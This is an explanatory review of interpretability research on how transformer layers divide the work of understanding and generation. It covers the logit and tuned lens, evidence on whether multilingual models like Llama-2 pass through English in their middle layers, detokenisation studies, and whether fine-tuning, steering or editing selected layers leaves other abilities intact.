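# Which Layers of a Language Model Handle Understanding and Generation, and Whether Selected Layers Can Be Changed Safely

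## How text passes through the layers of a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes, for every word-piece in its vocabulary, the probability that this piece comes next. To produce an answer, a program picks one piece according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The layers share one structure but differ in their parameters, the numbers learned during training. Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023, comes in versions with 32, 40 and 80 layers.

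Many researchers think these layers divide the work, with some used mainly to understand the input and others to generate the output. If the division is clear enough, a developer could retrain or adjust a few layers without changing the model's other abilities or its safety training. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, because the experiments need access to a model's internal values.

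### From tokens to a prediction

The word-pieces are called tokens. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) ran the sentence "The Space Needle is in the city of" through GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. The sentence has nine tokens. Seven are whole words, and the other two are "Need" and "le", which make up "Needle".

The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that is the same wherever the token occurs. "Need" therefore starts out with the vector it would have in a headline such as "Why We Need Sleep", and nothing yet connects it with a tower. Each layer then adds an update to the vector at each position. The vector at a position after a given layer is its hidden state, and the rule for getting from one layer to the next is short:

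h(j) = h(j−1) + f_j(h(j−1))

Here h(0) is the embedding, h(j) is the hidden state after layer j, and f_j is what layer j computes. The function f_j takes in the hidden states of the current position and all earlier positions, but never later ones. The short form omits these inputs, but *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) writes them out in full.

f_j has two parts, attention and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between positions. Each position computes a query, and every position up to that point supplies a key and a value. The better a key matches the query, the more of its value attention adds. The feed-forward part works on each position alone. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries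 of the longer list are the layer's neurons.

In the example, attention can bring information from "Space" and "Need" to the position of "le", so that the hidden state there represents the tower rather than a word fragment. Feed-forward parts can add what the model has learned about the tower, and attention can carry the relevant information to the last position, "of", where the model predicts the next token. After layer 28, the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, turns the hidden state at "of" into one score per token. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When Hase and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" and left the other five tokens unchanged, that probability fell to 0.001.

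Each layer adds an update to the vector rather than replacing it, so the final hidden state is the sum of the embedding and all the updates. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, a view that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that the stream is the only channel between layers. Whatever layer 5 adds is still there for layer 25 to use, unless a layer in between adds its opposite. Changing only layer 5's weights therefore still alters the input of every layer above it.

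Some of the newest models, such as DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek, 2026), use several parallel streams instead of one. Each layer takes a mixture of the streams as its input, and a matrix mixes the streams with one another between layers. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) reports that most tools for looking inside language models assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. Findings about layers in Llama or GPT-J therefore need to be retested before they are applied to these models.

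### The three-stage account

On this account, early layers turn the tokens of a particular language into meanings, middle layers work on those meanings in a form shared across languages, and late layers turn the result into words in the language of the answer. For example, researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, asked the model for the opposite of "small" in several languages. Each time, the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness became active and triggered a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question.

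Wendler and colleagues give layer ranges for the three stages in one task, translating single words into Chinese with the 80-layer Llama-2-70B. They place the first stage in layers 1–40 (half the model), the second in layers 41–70 and the third in layers 71–80 (an eighth). They based these ranges on the logit lens, a technique that applies the unembedding to hidden states before the final layer.

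Versions of this account agree more on its outline than on what the middle layers contain. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) hypothesizes that models solve the task in English in these layers while drawing on knowledge from several languages. Wendler and colleagues instead describe concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) examines models trained from scratch on different mixtures of languages and finds nearly identical representations across languages, with language-specific decoding in the later layers. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) places multi-step reasoning in the middle layers. It also cites studies in which the deepest layers do rather little, which fits poorly with the idea that they perform an essential last stage. The account therefore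 needs to be tested on each task and model, because it may hold for one and not another.

If different layers do different jobs, developers could change one behavior by training only the layers responsible for it. *LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) describes training only the final layers of Qwen-3-32B and Bloom-7.1B, which hold 3–5% of the parameters. It reports that the models then answered in the language the user asked for over 98% of the time, about the same as after training the whole model. Training fewer layers saves computing, and it might also have narrower side effects. If reasoning happens in the middle layers, a developer who leaves those layers alone might hope to leave reasoning unchanged too.

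Training only some of a model's layers does not guarantee that its other abilities survive, so they have to be measured. If training changes only the last few layers, the layers below them still produce the same hidden states for any given text. But every prompt, on any subject, passes through the changed layers before the model outputs a word, and once one word of the answer differs, the lower layers process a different text from there on. Training early layers offers even less protection, because all later layers then receive inputs they were not trained on.

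### Reading a prompt and writing an answer use the same layers

A standard transformer runs every layer for every token it reads and every token it writes. The labels "understanding" and "generation" can wrongly suggest that the model uses its early layers to read the prompt and its late layers to write the answer.

Engineers distinguish two phases of a run, prefill and decoding. *Stability Implies Redundancy* (2026) describes prefill as the phase in which the model processes all the prompt's tokens once and stores their keys and values, layer by layer, in a cache. In decoding, the model reuses the cache and produces the answer one token at a time. To produce each further token, it embeds the latest one and passes it through all the layers, starting with the first. If Llama-2-70B reads a prompt of 100 tokens and writes 50, each of its 80 layers runs on 149 positions, because processing the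 last prompt token yields the first answer token and the fiftieth answer token needs no further processing. "Early" and "late" describe a layer's position in the stack, not whether it runs during prefill or decoding.

Prefill and decoding make different demands on the layers, though. In *POP*, He, Fu and colleagues (2026) estimated how much a model's error would grow in each phase if they shut off a given layer's updates. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which also handles images. The final layers scored near zero in prefill and extremely high in decoding. The first few layers had moderate scores in both phases, so generating text depends on the "understanding" layers too.

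He and colleagues then skipped roughly the last third of the layers for every prompt token except the final one, and used all the layers for that token and the generated ones. Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 79.7% to 77.3%, and its average over eight benchmarks fell from 70.2% to 68.5%. The skipped layers still computed keys and values for the cache. The experiment supports a modest version of the three-stage account, in which late layers matter mostly at positions where the model has to predict a new token, and much less where it only stores context. The final prompt token is also a predicting position, even though it is part of the text being read.

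Some designs deliberately avoid running every layer. *You Only Cache Once* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a model whose upper part reuses a cache from its lower part, so prompt processing can stop early without changing the output. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3n* reports that the model's top layers share the keys and values of a middle layer, which makes prompt processing twice as fast as in Gemma 3 4B. *LayerSkip* (2024) presents a training method that lets a model generate tokens after running only some of its layers, but with lower accuracy.

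### Ways of changing a model at chosen layers

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new examples and by default adjusts all its weights. Selective fine-tuning updates some layers and holds the others fixed.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small addition to some of the matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 addition to it is the product of two thin matrices that together hold 65,536.

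Steering means adding a vector to the hidden states at one or more layers while the model runs, without changing its weights. The vector can be, for instance, the average difference between hidden states on cheerful texts and on gloomy ones.

Editing rewrites a small part of a model's weights to change a particular fact. ROME, the main method in the experiments by Hase and colleagues, alters the second feed-forward matrix of a single layer so that GPT-J completes a sentence about Paris, for example, with a false answer.

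### What it can mean that a layer "handles" something

Papers often say that a layer "handles" syntax, facts, or the choice of language. This can mean at least four different findings, each with its own test.

- The property can be read from the layer. A simple classifier, or probe, recovers it from the hidden states there.
- Changing the layer's hidden states changes the property in the output. Steering tests this, and so does activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run into another.
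- The model fails at the task without the layer. The test is ablation: remove the layer, or set its updates to zero, and see what breaks.
- Training or editing the layer improves the result.

Probing takes less compute than training, but probe results alone are not a reliable guide to which layers to train, or even which to steer. In *Stories in Space* (2026), layer 9 was about the best layer for probes, yet steering along the probe's direction at a single layer did not change the model's behaviour. The shift showed up at the targeted layer and faded within a few layers. It reached the output only when the experimenters steered a range of layers.

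Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap within one layer. They split the hidden states at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into separate features and removed some of them while the model judged statements true or false. Removing features that weighed heavily in a truth probe, but to which the model's answer was not especially sensitive, flipped 6% of answers. Removing features that mattered to both flipped 13–27%, depending on how many they removed. The gap was smaller, about 10% against 6%, when they repeated the test on five resamples of the data. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse mismatch in an image model trained to count objects, where some middle-layer states influenced the answer although a probe could barely read the count from them.

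Hase and colleagues report the most awkward case for anyone who wants to change a model, because even a causal test failed to show where to intervene. They started from causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In this method, researchers run the model on the Space Needle sentence and store the hidden states, then run it again with noise on the subject, which lowers the probability of "Seattle" to 0.001. They then copy the stored states from a few neighbouring layers into the noisy run and measure how much of the lost probability returns. If much of it returns, those layers carry the fact, at least in the sense that changing their states changes the answer.

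Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J this way and then used ROME to overwrite each fact at various layers. Tracing was a poor guide to where edits would work best. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be stored in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but edits at layer 6 still changed them.

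One reservation is that ROME achieved on average more than 96% of the largest possible change at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Still, they report the same outcome with other editing methods, models and datasets. The residual stream makes the result less surprising. An edit at layer 6 probably does not have to delete the old fact, since it can add enough of the new one to outweigh what the other layers contribute.

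## Decoding the middle layers into words, and the question of latent language

Wendler and colleagues derived their layer ranges for Llama-2-70B using the logit lens, which decodes a model's intermediate hidden states into words. Most claims that a language model "thinks in English" rest on the same technique, so its weaknesses also affect much of the three-stage account.

### The logit lens

A model normally applies its unembedding once, to the hidden state that leaves the last layer. But hidden states have the same length after every layer, so a researcher can apply the unembedding to any of them. The procedure has three steps:

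1. Run the model on a prompt and store the hidden state h(j) at the last position after layer j.
2. Apply the normalisation that the model uses before its unembedding, which rescales the vector to a standard length.
3. Apply the unembedding U and softmax, exactly as after the last layer. (Researchers call the scores before softmax "logits", hence the name.)

In one line:

P_j = softmax(U · norm(h(j)))

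Here P_j is the distribution over the vocabulary after layer j. Doing this at every layer gives a series of next-word predictions, the last of which is the model's actual output.

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of two tokens, "flower" and its Chinese equivalent 花, with hidden states of three entries and no normalisation. The unembedding row is (1, 0, 0) for "flower" and (0, 1, 0) for 花. If the hidden state after some middle layer is (2, 1, 3), "flower" scores 2 and 花 scores 1, so softmax gives "flower" a probability of e²/(e² + e¹), or 73%. If the state near the end of the stack is (1, 3, 0), 花 gets e³/(e¹ + e³), or 88%. Through the lens, the English word seems to turn into the Chinese one between these two layers.

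The third entry contributed to neither score. It could be 3 or −40 without changing the reading, although a later layer might use that entry to determine that the answer has to be in Chinese. With normalisation, the third entry has a small effect, because a large value shrinks the other two when the vector is rescaled. "Flower" would then get 61% instead of 73% but would still come first.

In the residual stream, the final hidden state is h(j) plus the updates of all later layers. The logit lens sets those updates to zero, so a reading is what the model would predict if the later layers added nothing. Readings often make sense, even though models aren't trained to run that way, because all layers add to the same stream. A direction that stands for "flower" at the end of the stack therefore tends to mean something similar a few layers earlier.

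The technique was first used in 2020, on GPT-2. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-2's decoded guesses moved more or less steadily towards the final answer.

### The tuned lens

The logit lens gave much worse results on other models. Belrose and colleagues got nothing interpretable from it in GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21 of 32. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token in more than half the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible next token.

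They also found that, averaged over many texts, the lens gives some tokens more probability than the final layer does. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, this bias was 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, a small and a large model from one family, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

Belrose and colleagues trace these failures to two causes. Later layers may add a roughly constant amount on average, which the logit lens leaves out. And the directions that carry a given piece of information drift from layer to layer, so the unembedding misreads earlier states. Their tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix A_j and a learned vector b_j for each layer:

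P_j = softmax(U · norm(A_j h(j) + b_j))

Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts A_j and b_j to make the decoded distribution as close as possible to the model's final output. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, this method gave less biased readings and better next-token predictions than the logit lens.

The final output is the wrong target, though, for someone checking whether the model takes a detour through English. In the toy case, a tuned lens would learn to turn (2, 1, 3) into something like (1, 3, 0), because such states end up there. It would decode the middle state as 花 rather than "flower", even though the hidden state itself hadn't changed. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens for this reason and used the cruder logit lens instead.

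### An English phase in Llama-2

Llama-2 suited Wendler and colleagues' question because its training text is 89.7% English, with only 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese. The total is two trillion tokens, so even the Chinese share comes to 2.6 billion. They ran the 7B, 13B and 70B versions on prompts with one obvious next word. At each layer, they recorded the probability the lens gave to that word and to its English equivalent.

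There were three kinds of prompt:

- Translation. The prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives a fifth French word, such as "fleur", and stops where the Chinese word should come. Other versions start from German or Russian.
- Repetition. The layout is the same, but the same Chinese word stands on both sides, so the model only has to copy it.
- Cloze. After two solved examples, the model sees a description of a thing with its name blanked out, and has to supply the name. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions in English, and the researchers translated them.

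Many tokens belong to no single language ("an" is common in English, French and German), so Wendler and colleagues chose their test words carefully. They searched Llama-2's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations and found 139, which let them read the probabilities of both versions directly from the lens. They repeated the experiments with 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words, after discarding any that began with the same token as the English version. Many of these words are more than one token long.

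All three model sizes showed the same pattern in translation into Chinese and in the Chinese cloze task. Neither the Chinese word nor the English one had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle, then declined while the Chinese word's probability slowly increased. In the last five layers, the Chinese word's probability rose sharply.

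For translation in the 70B model, they added two further measures. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the vocabulary. It is zero when one token has all the probability and about 15 bits when Llama-2's 32,000 tokens share it equally. Token energy estimates how much of a hidden state is relevant to predicting the next token. They calculated it by dividing the average squared cosine between the hidden state and the rows of the unembedding by the same average among the rows themselves, then taking the square root. A cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

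The toy states show how token energy behaves. The middle state (2, 1, 3) has a token energy of 0.60, because its largest entry points in a direction that neither token uses. The late state (1, 3, 0) has a token energy of 1. Llama-2-70B's values are far lower:

| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | More probable version of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
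| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

So by the second phase the lens assigns high probability to a next word that has the correct meaning but is in the wrong language. Token energy stays low throughout that phase and rises only when Chinese becomes the more probable language.

### Translating into English, or working with concepts near English

Wendler and colleagues propose that when Llama-2 translates "fleur" into Chinese, its middle layers hold a concept that is not a word in any language. In their view, the unembedding rows for English words lie closer to such concepts than the rows for Chinese words do, because the model saw much more English in training. The lens has to express every hidden state in tokens, so it outputs "flower" even if the model does not use that word itself. Their account differs from the obvious reading, in which the model translates "fleur" into "flower",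 works with the English word, and translates the result into Chinese at the end.

Softmax can also make a modest difference in how close the concept lies to two words look like a complete switch to English. In the toy case, a lead of one point gave "flower" 73%, and a lead of three would have given it 95%.

Wendler and colleagues rely mainly on token energy here. Low token energy means that most of the hidden state points away from all the tokens, so the model must be storing more there than an English word. This does not decide between the two readings, because a model that did translate into English would also have low token energy. It would still have to store the rest of the context, including the fact that the answer should be in Chinese. Wendler and colleagues themselves say that they understand little about how the concept space is structured, and that their analysis treats material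 for attention or for intermediate calculations only as noise.

The repetition task complicates both readings. When Llama-2 copied Chinese words, the probability of the Chinese word rose together with that of its English equivalent. In the other languages, the English word still tended to come first, even though copying needs no translation. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the model's vocabulary explains the difference, because all the Chinese words were single tokens and only 13% of the Russian ones were. The detour through English seems weaker when the vocabulary has a single token for the word.

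The readings agree about the end of the stack, which matters more for the three-stage account. In both, the word in the target language overtakes its English equivalent only late, around layer 70 of 80. Layers before the last ten may still determine the language, because the instruction to answer in Chinese is in the prompt and the hidden state could contain that information long before the lens detects it, like the third entry in the toy case. Testing this requires activation patching, which can change the language and the concept separately.

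### From single words to whole sentences

Tests that use word lists with one right answer differ greatly from how people use these models. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four newer models (Llama-3.1-70B, Mixtral-8x22B, Gemma-2-27B and Aya-23-35B) generate open-ended text in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, with 720 sentences per model. They counted each word as routed through English if its English equivalent appeared among the tokens decoded from the hidden states.

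In one example, Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake, and the lens decoded English words for "eau" (water), "lac" (lake) and "soleil" (sun) before the French ones, but not for grammatical words such as "du" and "le". More generally, the lens often decoded nouns and verbs in English first, but rarely did so for prepositions and articles in Llama and Aya. If the middle layers worked in English sentences, the grammatical words should have appeared in English too.

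The share of routed words varied considerably between models. For Mandarin, it was 71% in Gemma, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama and 41% in Aya, which Cohere trained on 23 languages. Schut and colleagues suggest that broader training data reduces routing, and that larger models may also have more room for separate languages. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Aya has half as many parameters as Llama but routes less. Some of the routing in European languages may also be spurious. For example, "water" is spelled the same in Dutch and English, so the lens cannot show which language the model was using.

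Schut and colleagues also tried to influence the output by adding steering vectors while the model generated text. They built the vectors for topics such as animals, using sentences in different languages. English vectors generally worked best, even when the output was in another language. They argue that this is evidence against a language-neutral concept space, where a vector built from Dutch sentences should work as well as one built from English sentences.

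That inference is weaker than it looks because a steering vector is estimated from a limited number of sentences, and a model trained mostly on English may represent English sentences with less noise. An English vector could then be a better estimate of a concept that all the languages share. Still, the experiment shows that directions taken from English text affect what the model writes in other languages, which reading hidden states alone could not show.

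They also suggest how their findings might be reconciled with those of Wendler and colleagues. A prompt with a single correct answer requires a particular token, while free writing allows many continuations. A model may also represent a concept in several forms and use only one of them when it writes.

### Models with other training languages

If English dominates the middle layers of Llama-2 because it dominates the training text, models trained on a different mix of languages should show a different pattern. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues tested this in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) by comparing Llama-2 with two other models, Swallow and LLM-jp, each with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers. Swallow is Llama-2 after further training on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese.

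Many of their Japanese words take more than one token, so they extended the lens to sequences. They decoded the first token at a given layer, fed it to the model as if the model had produced it, decoded the second token at the same layer, and multiplied the probabilities.

When the answer was in Japanese, Llama-2's middle layers decoded into English, Swallow's into a mixture of English and Japanese, and LLM-jp's mainly into Japanese. In the repetition and cloze tasks, English almost disappeared from LLM-jp's middle layers. The training data of Swallow and LLM-jp contained little or no French or Chinese. With these languages, LLM-jp's middle layers leaned towards Japanese when the answer was in Chinese and towards English when it was in French. A model can thus have more than one latent language, and the target language seems to influence which one appears. In Swallow's middle layers, English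 stayed ahead of Japanese. When Swallow translated between French and Chinese, Japanese appeared more when the target was French, the reverse of LLM-jp's pattern.

Zhong and colleagues also asked the models, in Japanese, in which month the school year starts in Japan. The right answer is April, but Llama-2's middle layers favoured "nine", for September, when American schools start. The right number appeared only in later layers. The wrong answer appeared once in Swallow, at layer 36, and never in LLM-jp. This is a single question, but it suggests that English-centred middle layers might carry cultural assumptions as well as vocabulary. It also fits badly with the idea that the middle layers work out the answer and the late layers just put it into words, because Llama-2's answer itself changed late.

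When a model is trained on more languages, its middle layers decode into a wider mix of languages. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) used prompts in 13 languages to compare Aya-23-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained mainly on English, and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a version of Llama-2 adapted to Chinese. In translation from English to Chinese, layers 20–27 of Aya's 32 gave probability to several languages, including Japanese, though English remained the strongest. Llama showed almost only English until the last layers, and Chinese dominated most layers of Chinese-LLaMA. Across 54 translation tasks, the output language had a significant effect on the probability of 12 of the 13 languages, and the input language on 7.

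An English-to-Chinese prompt already contains the English word, so it is a flawed test of whether the model passes through English. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) used translation pairs in which neither language was English. Llama-2-7B still gave English words a relatively high probability in many layers. The effect was weaker in Aya-23-8B and weakest in Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three, where the probability of target-language words also rose in earlier layers.

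Results for Alibaba's Qwen models, which were trained on large amounts of English and Chinese, are inconsistent. In *Getting More from Less*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024) found no English stage in Qwen1.5, although they used the same method to find one in Mistral-7B for Chinese, Japanese and Russian. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) usually identified English as the latent language of Qwen2.5, even for questions in Japanese. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports that Qwen-3 shifts towards English in earlier layers than the Japanese models Swallow and CAT-Thinking.

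The three Qwen generations may really differ, but the studies also measured them differently. Zhang and colleagues looked for the English version of a known answer, while *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* ran a language-identification program on the decoded tokens. That is a risky way to classify text as short as a token, particularly since Chinese and Japanese share many characters.

### Whether a consistent latent language helps

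*Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* tested whether a model does better when it sticks to the language it knows best, using translation tasks and questions about particular countries on Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and LLM-jp-3. To disturb the latent language, the experimenters filled between 20% and 100% of the maximum input length with text about the culture of a Japanese-, Chinese- or English-speaking region, followed by an instruction to act as if in that region. They scored how much the decoded distribution changed between neighbouring layers when the dominant language was not the one in question. A low score means a consistent latent language, so if the hypothesis were right, score and accuracy would be negatively correlated.

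For English questions with English filler, the correlation was −0.97 in LLM-jp-3 and +0.98 in Gemma 3. The paper concludes that a consistent latent language is not always necessary for good performance. The evidence for this is thin. Each correlation rests on five points, and in Gemma 3 the consistency score rounded to 0.02 at every filler length while accuracy fell from 29% to 12%. Something other than the latent language probably caused that drop, and the very long stretch of irrelevant text is an obvious candidate.

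Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, come closer to the opposite conclusion. They gave Gemma 2 (2B, 9B and 27B) and Qwen 2.5 (3B, 7B and 32B) multiple-choice questions in up to 122 languages. At every fourth layer, they compared the probabilities of the answer choices in the question's language and in English. In the smallest models, the English choices were more probable in the middle layers, and those in the question's language were more probable near the top. In Gemma 2 27B, the choices in the question's language were more probable from layer 22 onwards.

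Models tended to be less accurate in languages where they moved further from English. On a set of commonsense questions in ten languages, the correlation was about −0.9 for all three Qwen models. Their answers in these languages also agreed less with their answers in other languages, though on the 122-language reading test this correlation weakened from −0.4 in Qwen 3B to zero in Qwen 32B. Lim and colleagues suggest that a large model has enough capacity to store knowledge separately for each language.

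Correlations across languages could have other explanations, since languages also differ in script, amount of training text and how well the test questions were translated. But Lim and colleagues also steered hidden states towards English, which raised the accuracy of the smaller models, and away from English, which lowered it. So a middle stage that languages share seems useful, at least in smaller models. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* measured something different, whether a model keeps one latent language across layers, so the two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest.

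### Objections to the lens

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, raises two objections to any use of the logit lens. The lens assumes that middle layers store information in the format the output layer expects, and it doesn't test whether the decoded tokens play any part in the computation. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose a script, allows for the first problem by using the lens only on the last ten layers, because earlier readings can be unreliable. This also excludes most of the middle layers, where the question of latent language arises.

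In the second half of their work, Bayazit and colleagues applied three methods to the same hidden states: the logit lens, the tuned lens, and a method that does not decode them into words. For the third, they collected hidden states from texts in each language, modelled each language's states at a given layer as a cloud of points, and estimated which cloud a new state most probably belonged to.

The three methods indicated different latent languages. On exam questions in languages other than English, the logit lens assigned the most probability to English, while the tuned lens and the clouds favoured the language of the task. The results differed most in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1, between half and three-quarters of the way through the layers. They differed less in the most multilingual models, such as Apertus.

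Bayazit and colleagues conclude that each method captures a different aspect of the model and that none reveals a single internal language. The methods disagree partly because training pushes the tuned lens towards the language of the output, while the clouds respond to anything that distinguishes texts in one language from texts in another. A model processing a Turkish question has to keep track of the fact that the question is in Turkish, so a hidden state can lie in the Turkish cloud and still contain a concept whose nearest word is English. These results don't rule out the concept space that Wendler and colleagues proposed, but they do undermine the claim that the model "works in English", which describes only part of the hidden state.

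A further problem is that the output of a trained lens can depend on the language of the text it was fitted on. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, fitted the same type of lens once on English text and once on text in another language, then decoded identical hidden states with both. At one layer of Ministral-3-8B, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed about the top token for every prompt, while two lenses fitted on different text in the same language disagreed for at most 10% of prompts. In Qwen3.5-9B, English and German lenses disagreed for up to 87% of prompts.

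He, Shen and colleagues then broke down the scores into features shared by related tokens, such as translations of one word. At one layer of the Qwen model, the English and German lenses relied on the same main feature for 81% of prompts. The lenses therefore often decoded the same meaning, each into the language it was fitted on. The plain logit lens is not fitted, so this does not directly discredit the Llama-2 results. But it clearly shows that the language of the decoded words can come from the decoding method.

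The best way to judge how far the logit lens can be trusted on language is to compare it with a method that intervenes in the model. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) applied both the lens and activation patching to the same translation prompts. For translation into Norwegian Nynorsk, the lens gave English function words such as "the" a total probability of 1% at layer 16, 47% at layer 22 and 3% at layer 33. For translation into Russian, Cyrillic characters stayed at or below 10% until layer 23, then jumped to 38% at layer 24 and reached 97% by layer 33. Patching mostly located the changes at the same layers, so the lens and a causal test agree at least on when the output language emerges. *Language Defaults Before Content* interprets the earlier change, at layer 16, as a default to English and the Latin alphabet, which the model overrides about eight layers later if the target language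 needs another script. However, all the prompts translated from English, so the English words at layer 22 are weak evidence that the model would also go through English when translating from French to Russian.

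## How early and middle layers turn tokens into shared meanings

Early layers mostly process words that are already in the text. The logit lens is designed to show next-word predictions, so it shows almost nothing in the first half of Llama-2-70B. Researchers therefore study these layers with other tools, mainly probes, similarity between translations and intrinsic dimension.

### Measuring a layer without decoding it

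To build a probe, a researcher runs the model on many texts and stores the hidden states after one layer. To test whether that layer distinguishes nouns from verbs, the researcher labels each hidden state "noun" or "verb", trains a small classifier on most of these examples, and measures its accuracy on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes softmax(A · h(j) + b) with a learned matrix A and a learned vector b. Repeating the test at every layer shows where the property becomes easy to extract, but not whether the model itself extracts it.

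Researchers can measure how similarly a model represents a sentence and its translation without any training. They run the model on both, take the hidden state at the last token of each, and compute the cosine between the two. Unrelated sentences can also have similar hidden states, so researchers usually subtract the average cosine for unrelated pairs from the average for translations. If translations average 0.8 and unrelated sentences 0.7, the score is 0.1. A positive score means that translations have more similar hidden states than unrelated sentences do. It doesn't prove that those states encode a shared meaning, because translations also tend to share names, digits and a topic.

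Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe a cloud of points locally. A crumpled sheet of paper sits in three-dimensional space, but two coordinates are enough to locate any point on it. Likewise, hidden states with 4,096 entries may vary in far fewer independent ways. The estimate comes from distances between neighbouring points. In d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows like r^d, so reaching twice as many neighbours takes a distance 2^(1/d) times as large. That factor is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a sheet and 1.07 in ten dimensions. The estimator measures the factor and solves for d. This gives one number per layer for how many independent ways the states vary, but it doesn't show what the variation represents.

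### From word-pieces to words

Llama-2's tokeniser may split "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", and the model then has to assemble the word from these pieces. GPT-J does the same with "Need" and "le" to form "Needle". Researchers call this detokenisation. It has to happen at the last piece, because only that position can receive information from all the others.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) first tested whether Llama-2-7B distinguishes words from non-words. They took 10,000 English words of two or more tokens and made non-words by shuffling the tokens, keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. Their probe labelled each hidden state as word or non-word by the majority label of its four nearest neighbours. On hidden states at the last token, its accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers and peaked at 89% at layer 13 of 32. At the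 second-to-last token it reached only 61%, so the probe was probably not just detecting common combinations of tokens.

They then split words that are normally a single token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked whether the hidden state at "ts" came to resemble the embedding of "cats". At layer 15, the intact word was the closest match for more than 80% of the split words. For words with typos, it was the closest match about 40% of the time.

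Words that always take several tokens have no embedding to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last token's hidden state into a new prompt with an instruction to repeat a word. With states from layers 5–7, the model wrote out the full word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input during training. For 23% of the words, no layer's hidden state led the model to produce the word.

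To find out which part of the model assembles a split word, Kaplan and colleagues removed the feed-forward updates that decoded to the full word, which occurred in about 5% of layers. The share of split words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while removing random updates had little effect. This test is somewhat circular, because it deletes the updates that decode to the word and then checks whether the word can still be recovered. A second test avoids this problem by asking the model to name the capital of a country whose name the researchers had split in two. Removing the same kind of update lowered accuracy from 88% to 41%, while removing random updates lowered it to 74%.

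Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to locate more precisely where a model combines the pieces of a split word. They measured success by how closely the split word's hidden state matched the intact word's near the end of Llama-2-7B. "Po" + "or" matched "poor" well (0.91), but "err" + "or" matched "error" badly (0.48). Both splits end in "or", so any difference must come from the first piece. Copying only the second layer's attention output from successful runs into failed ones closed 53% of the gap on average.

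They also tried pairs with the same first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". For these pairs, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the same layer's feed-forward output closed 53%. So attention carries information about the first piece to the last one, and the feed-forward part combines the two. When this fails, the model can misread the text. After "advance" + "d", it predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started "draft" or "diet".

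They place it in an earlier layer than Kaplan and colleagues do, but the two methods measure different things. Patching works as soon as the later layers can do the remaining processing, whereas decoding requires a state that already resembles the finished word.

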